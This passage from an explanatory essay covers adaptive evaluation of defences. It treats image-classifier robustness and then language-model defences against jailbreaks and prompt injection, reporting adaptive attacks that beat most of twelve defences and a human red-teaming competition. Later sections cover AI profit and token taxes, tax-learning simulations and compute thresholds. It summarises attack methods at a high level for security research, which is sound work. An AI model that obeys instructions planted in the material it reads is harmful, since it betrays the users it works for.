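| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so breaking all 13 does not mean that every published defence would fail. But they chose the defences before they knew the results and reported on every one. Nearly all the designers they contacted accepted that the attacks worked.

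Of the nine defences from 2018, the two that held up both used adversarial training. Designers search for the most damaging examples they can find, train the classifier on them, and repeat the search as the classifier improves. In terms of the formula above, they choose *f* to make *L* small, so they anticipate the attacker's best response when building the defence as well as when testing it. The classifier by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues was still right on 47% of attacked images. The other was right on only 15%, even though the changes to the images were smaller, but its designers had claimed little more than that.

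Adversarial training is only a partial defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to kinds of change that were not in the training. On a standard set of small images, the adversarially trained classifiers in *VanillaBench* (2026) lost accuracy on ordinary images and classified 27% to 64% of attacked ones correctly. The best of ten leaderboard models in *Auto-ART* (2026) reached about 71%. Defences with mathematical guarantees also survive adaptive testing, but the guarantees usually cover only the smallest of the changes that a person would fail to notice.

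### Twelve defences for language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, brought two new security problems. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for a user, and the model obeys them. Designers of defences mostly went back to testing against fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attacks that they had not adapted to the defence.

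*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-tested 12 of these defences. Some added protective instructions to the model's input, and others trained the model on known attacks, filtered inputs or outputs, or relied on a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one defence that relied on training, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a static test to 96% under adaptive attack.

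Attacks on a filter called PIGuard succeeded 71% of the time, so it was somewhat stronger than its rivals. Against MELON, which uses a hidden check, automated attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked. Secrecy therefore gave some protection, but much less than the designers' own tests had suggested.

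Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to defeat the defences. On a subset of the scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human entrants collectively succeeded in all of them. The search therefore missed weaknesses that people could find, but the result does not show that a typical person beats the program, because it compares one program with the combined efforts of a crowd. With image classifiers, by contrast, simple programs had found adversarial examples far more reliably than people did.

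The paper draws four lessons for evaluation:

- Small static tests mislead, because designers can fit a defence to the attacks on the list, and real attackers will use others.
- Automated attacks are worth running, but a defence that survives them may still be weak.
- People should try to break the defence too, with full details of how it works.
- Testers should check the results by hand, because the AI models that often grade such tests make mistakes and attackers can fool them.

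Nasr and colleagues think filters are still useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. Their results show what happens when a capable attacker makes a serious effort, but not how many attackers will make one.

Programs can probably do more of the work of designing attacks now than in 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". In *Claudini* (2026), AI research agents developed attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

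### Whether the assumed attacker is realistic

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large amount of computing power and, for some attacks, full access to the model. A common objection is that real attackers have neither. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot cannot normally inspect its internals, and may lose their account after a few suspicious attempts. *AutoDojo* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, uses an attacker that adapts to each defence but sees only what an outsider could see.

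Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. They accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as modern ciphers do, but breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone can obtain. A defence that can be broken by a cluster of ordinary processors in 24 hours doesn't offer comparable protection. Athalye and colleagues had made a similar point about image classifiers, arguing that a classifier is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

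This reply is convincing about knowledge of the design, which tends to spread, and about small differences in cost, which cheaper computing soon removes. It is less convincing when each attempt is expensive or risky for the attacker. A bank, for example, may reasonably want to know whether a fraudster would need five attempts or five million. A separate question is whether such a demanding standard suits laws and institutions.

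Evaluators could settle much of the disagreement by reporting success rates at several levels of attacker effort. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, against adaptive prompt injection in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The first figure alone would make the model look fairly safe. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would have succeeded in about 99% of cases, so some cases must have been much harder than others.

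UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, describes how a developer could have testers attack its safeguards, estimate how much effort a malicious user would need to evade them, and model how far that effort would deter misuse. This approach estimates the attacker's budget, whereas Nasr and colleagues assume it is large. Its result is more useful for deciding whether to release a product, but it depends on a guess about who the attackers are and how much they care.

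### Protocols for adaptive testing in 2026

By 2026 it was widely accepted that defences should be tested against attackers who adapt to them. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims about language models, and CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, had told evaluators that "evaluations need to be adaptive." There was less agreement on how to run these tests. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues found no standard, independent protocol for testing a newer class of defences, in which ordinary software outside the model decides which actions an AI agent may take.

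One paper proposes a test protocol in which the attacker knows the defence's policy and optimises against it. Testers measure how often attacks succeed, how much useful work the agent still does, how often it has to ask a person for approval, and how much the defence slows it down. The paper also reports a trial of part of the protocol on a defence called Progent, using a small open model. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without the defence and 4.2% with it, while an adaptive attack against the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time. The defence also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under standard attack from about 45% to 27%.

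The 2.6% is a lower bound, and a better attacker might easily raise it. In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues advise testers to check that their adaptive attacks do better than any others, because an attacker who knows more should not do worse. Narisetty and colleagues' adaptive attack did worse, which suggests that it was a poor attack. They think its wording may have made the agent less likely to follow the planted instructions. They also tried only one family of attacks on one weak model.

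Further results favour defences that do not rely on the model's own judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks from an AI attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that depended on the model protecting itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a proven guarantee with a measured defence. The proof rules out authorising a forbidden action, and no adaptive attacker managed to do so. The measured defence stopped 94% of injected instructions in a static test and 87% in an adaptive one. That fall is small compared with those that Nasr and colleagues found, but only the proven guarantee gives reason to expect that no future attack will do better.

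Comparing defences fairly takes much more work than testing one, because each defence needs its own adaptive attack. *RATION* (2026) tuned attacks against its own defence and then replayed them against rival defences. It warns that this may understate how vulnerable the rivals are, since the attacks were not adapted to them. Shared platforms such as AutoDojo and *PIArena* (2026) reduce the work by letting researchers plug in attacks, defences and tasks. On PIArena, an attack that learned from each defence's responses did much better than static attacks against nearly every defence, and defences that worked on one set of tasks often failed on others.

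Reporting rules are also becoming more specific. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls for every report on a defence to give the model version, the number of attempts allowed, whether the attacks were adaptive, how the testers validated their grading, and how much the defence reduced ordinary usefulness. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a test with only fixed attacks cannot support any claim about attackers who know the defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) follows a similar rule by reporting only figures from attackers who know the defence they face, and it names the one defence for which its budget did not allow such a test.

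Even a very strong adaptive attack would not reveal some evaluation errors. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a filter whose measured benefit depended on which text testers gave it during scoring. With the same attacks, prompts and grader, that choice alone determined whether the benefit was statistically significant in three of four comparisons or in none. Kerckhoffs's principle limits what testers may hide from the attacker, but testers also have to ensure that the defence gets no information in the test that it would lack in use.

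## Taxes on AI profits and use when taxpayers respond

Taxpayers look for ways around a tax, much as attackers look for ways around a filter. But the government may have wanted some of their responses, such as keeping staff instead of buying AI, so an evaluator has to start by identifying the tax's purpose.

### Aims that can conflict

Proposals to tax AI usually aim to raise revenue, slow the replacement of workers, or limit the wealth of AI company owners. Some aim at all three. The table shows how well four simplified taxes would probably meet each aim.

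| Tax | Revenue | Slowing automation | Limiting concentrated wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tax on AI companies' profits above a normal return | Good, if the profits stay in the country | Little effect | Owners keep less |
| A moderate tax on business use of AI, passed on in prices | Good, if businesses keep buying | Some effect, because AI costs more relative to workers | Little effect, because customers pay most of it |
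| A tax on business use so high that nobody buys | None | Strong effect, unless businesses run their own models | AI companies lose those sales |
| A yearly tax on very large fortunes | Good, if officials can find and value the assets | Little direct effect | Owners keep less |

A tax on above-normal profits does little to slow automation. The price that earns an AI company the most before tax also earns it the most after tax, so the company has no reason to sell less AI.

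Raising revenue can conflict directly with limiting concentration. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI would have to become before the government's share of the income it generates could fund a transfer worth 11% of GDP. If the US government captures 14.5% of that income, AI has to be about 5.6 times as productive as today's automation at the tasks it takes over. If the government captures a third, 3.2 times is enough. A concentrated market also lowers the requirement, because a company with few rivals earns extra profit that the government can tax. Opening the market to competitors would spread power more widely but make the transfer harder to fund. Nayebi stresses that this is a fiscal result, not an argument for monopoly.

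Nayebi's model takes the share that the government captures as an input, so companies in the model do not respond when the government tries to capture more. No tax rate collects more than 12.5% of profit from the invented firm that shifts its profits abroad, and a government could collect a third only by making shifting harder. Nayebi recognises this problem and recommends better enforcement and reporting alongside any change in rates.

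### The revenue-maximising top rate

Economists have a standard formula for the tax rate that raises the most money from high earners. Suppose an income tax charges a rate *τ* on income above a threshold *z*₀, and the *N* people above the threshold have an average income of *z*. The top bracket then raises

*τ* × *N* × (*z* − *z*₀).

Now suppose the government raises the rate by a small amount Δ*τ*. If nobody responded, it would gain

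Δ*τ* × *N* × (*z* − *z*₀).

But people will report less income, because they work less, take their pay in other forms or hide some of it. The elasticity *e* measures the size of this response. It is the percentage by which reported income rises when the share of an extra dollar that people keep, 1 − *τ*, rises by 1%. The higher rate reduces that share by a proportion Δ*τ*/(1 − *τ*), so average income falls by *e* × *z* × Δ*τ*/(1 − *τ*). The government loses tax at rate *τ* on the missing income:

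*τ* × *N* × *e* × *z* × Δ*τ*/(1 − *τ*).

Revenue peaks where the gain equals the loss. Writing *a* for *z*/(*z* − *z*₀), and cancelling what appears on both sides, this gives

(1 − *τ*)/*τ* = *ae*, or *τ* = 1/(1 + *ae*).

The number *a* describes the shape of the income distribution and is smaller when top incomes are further above the threshold. In the United States in 2007, the top 1% began at about $400,000 and averaged about $1.2 million, so *a* was 1.2/(1.2 − 0.4), or 1.5. With *a* fixed, the best rate depends only on *e*.

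| Elasticity *e* | Revenue-maximising top rate when *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.17 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 57% |
| 1 | 40% |

For example, if the top tax rate rises from 50% to 51% and top earners don't respond, each pays $8,000 more on average. The share they keep of each extra dollar falls from 50% to 49%, a drop of 2%. If *e* is 0.25, their reported income falls by 0.5%, or $6,000 each on average. The government loses $3,000 in tax on that income, so its net gain is $5,000 per top earner. If *e* is 1, reported income falls by $24,000 and the government loses $12,000 in tax, leaving it $4,000 worse off.

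The formula allows for behaviour, which makes it a big improvement on a static test, but it gives no weight to the welfare of the people who pay. It assumes that income leaving the top bracket is not taxed elsewhere and that one person's response has no effect on other people's incomes. An evaluator also has to assume that the *e* measured under the old tax will apply under the new one. For the invented firm, *e* is 2.25 at a 10% tax and 3 at 25%. With no threshold, *a* is 1, so an evaluator who measured *e* at 10% would recommend a rate of 31%, when revenue peaks at 25%. That mistake would cost the government only about 5% of the possible revenue because changing the rate alone did not change *e* much, but changes in the rest of the tax system can change it much more.

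### Why the elasticity depends on loopholes

Reported income can fall because people work less or because they find a deduction, and *e* counts both. How much people work may depend mostly on their tastes, but the deductions they can find depend on the law. In *Tax Bases, Tax Rates and the Elasticity of Reported Income*, Kopczuk examined US tax returns from around the two big tax reforms of the 1980s and found that the response to tax rates depended on which deductions were available. Kopczuk concludes that the elasticity is "not a structural parameter" and that policymakers can partly control it. In the Lucas critique's terms, *e* belongs in *θ*(*λ*), where the settings *λ* include the whole tax code and the tax authority's budget.

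This can make a tax look worse than it would be, as well as better. If an evaluator measures *e* while loopholes are open, the figure will be too high for a reform that both raises rates and closes the loopholes. *Saez and Diamond explain taxes in the Journal of Economic Propaganda*, a critical blog post, quotes the economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez making this argument. They accept that *e* is probably higher for top earners in a system with many ways to avoid tax, but say the natural response is to eliminate those ways. For a broad tax with no deductions they use an *e* of 0.17, which gives the 80% in the table. The post accuses them of assuming away the hard part. Both sides have a point, since the 80% rate makes sense only if the deductions are also removed. A legislature that kept them would face the higher elasticity.

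*Tax planning by multinational firms*, an OECD working paper, finds that strong rules against tax avoidance are associated with less profit shifting but also with higher compliance costs.

### Evidence on profit shifting and wealth taxes

AI companies' profits come largely from software, model weights and patents, which a company can transfer to a foreign subsidiary without moving any people. The behaviour of other multinationals is probably the best guide to how AI companies might respond to a profits tax.

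The longest series of estimates comes from *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, which compares profits with wages. In Ireland in 2015, foreign-owned firms made about eight dollars of profit for each dollar of wages, and local firms about 50 cents. Gidron and colleagues assume that without profit shifting, the foreign-owned firms would have had the same ratio as local ones, and they count the excess profit as shifted. On this measure, multinationals moved 4% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 1975 and 34% in 2023. The shifting in 2023 cost governments about 8% of all corporate tax revenue.

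The share of foreign profits that companies shifted grew by 0.7 percentage points a year until 2015 and then fell by 0.3 points a year, after governments had begun a coordinated effort against avoidance. US multinationals account for all of the decline since 2018. The United States had just cut its corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and introduced new rules against shifting, so it is hard to know whether companies responded to the lower rate or the stricter rules. After eight years of reform, companies still shifted about a third of their foreign profits, although the OECD, the international body that led the effort, had predicted in 2015 that its measures would make profit-shifting schemes ineffective.

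In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a 15% minimum tax on multinationals' profits, and many began to apply it in 2024. In 2026 the signatories exempted companies headquartered in the United States from parts of it. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so a forecast made in 2024 that treated the minimum tax as fixed would already be wrong for those companies.

*Profit Shifting of Multinational Corporations Worldwide* (Garcia-Bernardo and Janský, 2021) uses companies' country-by-country reports to estimate that they shifted more than $850 billion in profits in 2017, mostly to countries with effective tax rates below 10%. It also finds that a curve fits the relationship between tax rates and profits much better than a straight line. An evaluator who extended a straight line from moderate tax differences between ordinary countries to a country with almost no tax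 would therefore misestimate the profits there.

Neither estimate covers AI companies separately, and the wage comparison may work badly for them because a heavily automated company would have high profits relative to wages even if it shifted no profits. Gidron and colleagues report that differences in capital, industry and research spending did not explain the excess in 2015, but few companies then could have replaced much of their workforce with software.

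Responses to wealth taxes vary greatly between countries. In Switzerland, where each canton sets its own rate, Marius Brülhart and colleagues found in 2022 that cutting the tax by one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43% after six years. About a quarter of the effect came from people moving between cantons, and very little from extra saving. In Sweden, David Seim's 2017 study implies that the same cut would have raised reported wealth by less than 0.3%. The studies used different methods and time spans, but enforcement also differed. Swedish banks reported their customers' holdings to the tax authority, while Swiss taxpayers declared their own. The founder of a private AI company would be a difficult case even for the Swedish system, because shares that do not trade have no market price.

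### A tax on tokens

A government can avoid some of these problems by taxing the use of AI, because customers are harder to move than patents. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) sets out a tax on tokens, charged as a percentage on top of what an AI company bills for them. The tax is due in the customer's country, so a company can't lower it by running its models in a low-tax country, and countries without AI companies still receive revenue. Companies with revenue below a set threshold would not pay.

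Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption. They would exempt AI that one business sells to another, because taxing business inputs distorts production and discourages investment. This exemption is conventional for a tax meant to raise revenue, but odd for one meant to protect jobs. A firm that replaces its call-centre staff with an AI system is buying an input, so the exemption would seem to cover the purchases that displace workers. Irwin and colleagues nevertheless present their proposal as a kind of robot tax, meant to remove companies' tax reasons for preferring machines to people.

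The company that owns the computers would collect the information. When an AI company runs its models in a rented data centre, the cloud provider would count the billed tokens, work out the tax and report it to the government. The provider would try up to three kinds of audit:

1. In a black-box audit, the provider checks the reported number of tokens against its own records, without seeing inside the model.
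2. If that fails, it applies a norm tax, based on the average number of tokens that a model of that type uses.
3. If that fails too, outside auditors inspect how the model generated its output. Irwin and colleagues call this a white-box audit.

Irwin and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to do the first two reliably, so for now the tax would depend on white-box audits, which companies will resist because they expose trade secrets. Their proposal is mainly a call for research. It includes a security-style threat model in which the adversary is a profit-maximising company that knows everything about its own models and wants to pay less tax.

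| Likely response | Proposed countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Report fewer tokens by dividing the same text into tokens differently | Watermarks or secure hardware that verify the count |
| Secretly run a cheaper model than the customer is paying for | Tests that identify the model |
| Misreport hidden reasoning tokens, which auditors cannot see | Estimates of the number from questions and answers alone |
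| Stop buying tokens and run an open model on one's own computers | A register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware |
| Move the company to a country with lower taxes | Thresholds, exemptions for small firms and a gradual start |

All the technical countermeasures need further research, and some would create new ways to avoid tax. Suppose the norm for a type of model is 1,000 tokens per request, and a company's requests really use 3,000. It can report 1,000, attract no suspicion and escape tax on two-thirds of its use. The norm prevents companies from reporting almost nothing, but those that use more than the norm can still report only that amount. Irwin and colleagues also suggest calculating norms from AI companies' own usage data. If many companies under-reported, the norm would fall.

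The cloud provider may not be a neutral auditor either. Google, for instance, runs its own models in its own data centres. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company that is both AI developer and cloud provider, but that company would then be checking its own tax return.

A company could also reduce what it owes under a tax on tokens by selling them cheaply and charging more for untaxed services, such as a monthly subscription, technical support or a finished piece of work. The US House bill described earlier would make this less rewarding, because it would tax AI revenue instead whenever that would raise more.

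Irwin and colleagues answer five objections:

- **The tax would discourage innovation.** They accept that innovative firms tend to move to places with lower taxes. They reply that careful design can limit this, and that a tax on consumption does not discourage investment in the way a tax on capital does.
- **It would keep AI expensive and slow its spread.** They would start the tax only when AI is producing transformative growth, and think the economic risks outweigh the benefit of lower prices.
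- **The United States or China could block it.** Washington threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues think a coalition of countries would be harder to intimidate than one acting alone.
- **A tax on computation would be easier to audit.** They agree that it might be, but point out that the tax would shrink as models became more efficient, even if each token replaced as much human work as before. They are open to combining the two taxes.
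- **Running the tax would be a bureaucratic nightmare.** They expect the cost to be small compared with the revenue that governments would otherwise lose.

The reply about computation works for a fixed charge per token, but the proposed tax is a percentage of the price. If greater efficiency halves the price of a token, the tax on it also halves.

The plan to wait for transformative growth conflicts with another of their arguments. They compare a state that depends on AI revenue to one that depends on oil, and warn that governments must pass the tax before they lose their reasons for looking after citizens. A legislature could reconcile the two by passing the tax now but delaying its effect until AI profits reach a set level. Companies would then have years to prepare for the tax or campaign for its repeal.

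Irwin and colleagues do not estimate how much the tax would raise. They recommend simulating it with artificial agents that respond to prices, as researchers have already done for income tax.

### The AI Economist

The best-known simulation is the AI Economist, from Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually does more of whatever earned a high reward. Learning takes place on two levels. Simulated workers learn how to earn a living under whatever taxes they face, and a simulated government, the planner, learns which taxes produce the best results once the workers have responded. In symbols, the planner looks for the tax schedule *τ* that maximises

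*W*(*τ*, *b*(*τ*)),

where *W* is social welfare and *b*(*τ*) is how the workers behave when each does the best it can under *τ*. A static evaluation would keep *b* fixed.

Each kind of learner can easily disrupt the other's training, since the workers' rewards change whenever the planner tries new tax rates. Zheng and colleagues therefore staggered the training. The workers first learned without taxes. They then faced almost random tax rates, which taught them to respond to many different schedules. The planner began to concentrate on rates that had worked well only after this, while the workers continued to adapt.

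The first test was a simple economy in which 100 workers each choose how many hours to work, once. Economists already know the best tax for this case from a formula that Saez derived in 2001:

*τ*(*z*) = (1 − *G*)/(1 − *G* + *ae*).

*G* is the value society places on an extra dollar for people with incomes above *z*, relative to its value for an average person. If *G* is zero, this becomes the top-rate formula. The AI Economist produced nearly the same tax schedule as the Saez formula and the same level of welfare, so the learning method can find the right answer in a case where economists already know it.

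The main experiments used a small game world in which workers move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. Workers differ in how much they earn per house. The game lasts ten tax years, and at the start of each year the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets. The government shares out the revenue equally. Without being told to specialise, the less skilled workers learned to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled learned to buy them and build.

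The workers also found a way to avoid tax. The planner's schedule had its highest rates on middle incomes and lower rates on much of the range above them, so skilled workers earned a lot in some years and little in others. Suppose, for example, that the first 100 coins a year are taxed at 60% and anything more at 20%. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 120 in total. One who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 60 on the first 100 coins and 20 on the rest, or 80 in total. Under a schedule whose rates rise with income, varying earnings this way would increase the total tax, and Zheng and colleagues did not see this behavior when they gave the workers a version of the US federal schedule.

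Even with this avoidance, the AI Economist did better than the Saez formula in the game world. The two measures in the table are a sum of the workers' utilities weighted toward those with low incomes, and equality multiplied by total output.

| Game world | Gain in weighted utility over the Saez tax | Gain in equality × output over the Saez tax |
|---|---|---|
| Open map, 4 workers | 8% | 12% |
| Open map, 10 workers | 2% | 8.6% |

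The 8% and 12% gains come from one map with four workers, and both were smaller with ten. An earlier paper of the same name, by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), reported a 16% gain in the trade-off between equality and output. They also tested a learned tax on people playing a version of the game for money. It did only about as well as the Saez tax on that trade-off, but better on weighted utility.

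The comparison was fair to the Saez formula in one important way, because it used the elasticity that gave the formula its best result. Zheng and colleagues first estimated the elasticity as an economist would, by varying a flat tax and observing total income, and got about 0.87. They then ran the Saez tax with many elasticities and found that a value of about 3 produced the most welfare. With *a* at 1.5 and *G* at zero, those two values would mean top rates of 43% and 18%. So an evaluator relying on the first estimate would have chosen a poor policy, even with perfect data from a wide range of tax rates. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the discrepancy to trade between workers, whose effects the formula leaves out. When the tax on high incomes rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the poorest workers lost income although their own tax rate had not changed.

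### Does the simulation escape the Lucas critique?

Zheng and colleagues write that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because the workers adapt along with the policy. Since the workers learn again under each policy, the method does avoid the mistake Lucas described most directly, which is carrying over a savings rate or an elasticity from an old tax regime to a new one.

The workers' skills, their dislike of work and the list of things they can do stay the same whatever the tax. A worker in the four-person world has 50 actions: four directions of movement, 44 kinds of trade offer, building a house and doing nothing. None of them lets a worker leave the map, hide coins, set up a company or vote against the planner. The simulation calculates each worker's income from the actual change in its coins, so evasion is impossible. Workers can adjust within the rules, including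 by moving income between years to avoid tax, but they cannot change the rules.

The missing actions may not matter much for the poorer workers, but they are the main ones for the owner of an AI company. Tax authorities' experience with multinationals suggests that companies respond to a profits tax largely by changing where they record income, and the game has no second country. A new tax can also create new options, such as a financial product designed to escape it, which no list drawn up in advance could include. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls the AI Economist's results suggestive, because its ranking of taxes depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on the absence of responses outside the modelled actions. An advantage of 8%, or 2% with ten workers, could easily disappear if the richest worker could send coins abroad.

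The income-timing trick is still good evidence for the method, because nobody programmed it and a model with a fixed elasticity would not have revealed it. Simulated taxpayers can combine their available actions in unexpected ways, so the results should become more informative as designers add realistic actions. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use in real policy.

### Larger populations and language-model taxpayers

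Rawat describes a later and much larger simulation, by Mi and colleagues from 2024, in which up to 10,000 households choose how much to work, spend and save in an economy calibrated to US data. These households also learned to avoid tax. A 2025 successor by Mi and colleagues reports that its learned policy produced four times the GDP per person of the Saez tax and nineteen times that of the 2022 US income tax. No plausible change in income tax would raise US GDP per person nineteenfold, which suggests that the simulated economy reacts to taxes very differently from the real one, despite being calibrated to US data.

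In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the learning programs with language models. They gave each of up to 100 workers a skill level drawn from US census data and a written persona, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who thinks high taxes punish success. Every worker was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Workers read about their recent income and taxes, then chose how many hours to work. Another copy acted as the planner and proposed changes to the tax brackets.

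This makes it easy to include people with different attitudes and to read the reasons the models give for their choices. But the language-model planner did worse than the Saez tax in the detailed comparisons, although the paper's summary describes an improvement over it. In one test, the planner raised welfare by 93% over the US schedule, while the Saez-style tax raised it by 114%. Karten and colleagues report that their planner came within 10% to 35% of the Saez optimum, and the Saez calculation had the advantage of starting from the planner's own solution.

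Two further tests show how much such results depend on the set-up. The planner achieved 62% of the best possible welfare when it could change taxes every eight steps, before workers had finished adapting, and 90% with 128 steps between changes. Removing the planner's instruction to settle on tax rates that had worked well reduced its score from 85% to 63%. If the planner's results depend that much on its prompt, the wording of a worker's description could plausibly change the measured response to a tax.

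Choosing hours is also the only economic decision these workers make. They cannot trade or move income between years, so they have fewer ways to avoid tax than the workers in the AI Economist. A language model's training data may cover shell companies and offshore trusts, but in this simulation the model can only output a number of hours. Researchers could let such models propose tax schemes, but would then need a way to work out what each scheme does.

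The most original addition is voting. In some runs, workers decide each year whether to keep the planner or replace it with a rival who campaigns on a different tax plan. Karten and colleagues say this mitigates the Lucas critique by letting the rules evolve with the economy. Voting does add a simple form of rule-changing, which the AI Economist lacks. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and left the third about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of the winner. But each worker has one vote, and rich workers cannot pay for a campaign or threaten to leave, as an AI company facing a new tax could.

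## Caps and thresholds when developers respond

A cap or threshold changes a company's legal obligations at a single point, whereas a tax usually affects the company at every level of activity and so produces a gradual response. Companies far from the cap or threshold have no reason to change anything, but those close to it may escape the rule with a small adjustment. An evaluator therefore has to find out how many companies are near the line and how difficult it would be for them to cross it.

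### Caps on inputs, capabilities and ownership

Some rules limit an input to AI, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Other rules limit what a model can do, or how much one actor may own or control. The table gives invented examples of these rules, each with a way to obey it while giving up little power.

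| What the rule limits | Invented rule | A response that keeps most of the power |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No model may use more than a set number of operations | Find a training method that gets more from each operation |
| Capability | No company may sell a model that passes a set test of hacking skill | Keep the model for the company's own use |
| Ownership or market share | No company may hold more than 30% of the market for AI services | Sell part of the business to an ally and keep control through contracts |

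A cap forbids training above a set amount of compute. Most compute limits in current law are only thresholds that trigger duties, such as reporting and testing. A developer that accepts these duties may train a model of any size.

Compute thresholds identify powerful models for closer examination, but they do not limit how many such models a company may own or how much power it may hold. They guard against an AI-driven power shift indirectly, by helping a government find out who is building the most capable systems.

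### The thresholds in Europe and California

Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced models if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

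A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies, and the Commission can designate a model below it whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases, so keeping a model in-house may not exempt it.

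The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the published summary of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Union, 2026) lists no change to the compute threshold. The amendments responded to problems such as missing technical standards, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and must do so when technological developments make it necessary. As of April 2026, it had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

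California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European one (Rahman, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, May 2026). Developers above it must meet transparency requirements, report incidents, and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. Rahman cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its 2025 model GPT-5, which is well above the European threshold but below California's.

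An earlier American threshold, set by President Biden's 2023 executive order, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. An evaluation that tested only how developers would behave under the order would have missed the revocation, the response that mattered most.

### How bunching reveals a response

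Bunching is the clustering of actors just on the favourable side of a threshold. Suppose that models above 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP (which is 10²⁵) face duties that cost their developer $4 million per model. A developer that would prefer to use *c* × 10²⁴ FLOP can train just under the line instead, and loses (*c* − 10)² million dollars because the model is less useful. Staying under the line is its best response if

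(*c* − 10)² < 4,

which means any *c* between 10 and 12. The table shows the effect on 85 invented models.

| Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Models without the rule | Models if every developer plays its best response | Models if only some developers respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 9–10 | 18 | 51 | 31 |
| 10–11 | 17 | 0 | 8 |
| 11–12 | 16 | 0 | 12 |
| 12–13 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

A static test predicts that the duties will apply to 48 of these models. If every developer plays its best response, they apply to 15.

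An evaluator with real data would see something like the last column and have to estimate the second. A smooth line through the bands away from the threshold, from 19 down to 15, suggests 18, 17 and 16 for the bands in between. There are then 13 more models than expected just below the threshold and 13 fewer above it, so about 13 developers moved. If there were extra models below the threshold but no matching gap above it, the evaluator should suspect another cause, such as a common size of computer cluster. The gap's width also indicates how much developers dislike the duties, since some gave up nearly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to avoid them.

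Bunching just below a limit can reflect compliance or avoidance, depending on the kind of rule. Under a true cap, developers who wanted to go further have to stop at the limit, so a cluster there is the expected result of compliance. Under a threshold that triggers duties, the cluster consists of developers avoiding those duties. Their avoidance may still do some good if they train weaker models, but it does none if they get the same capability from less compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that developers have a reason to get under the threshold "without necessarily making those models less dangerous."

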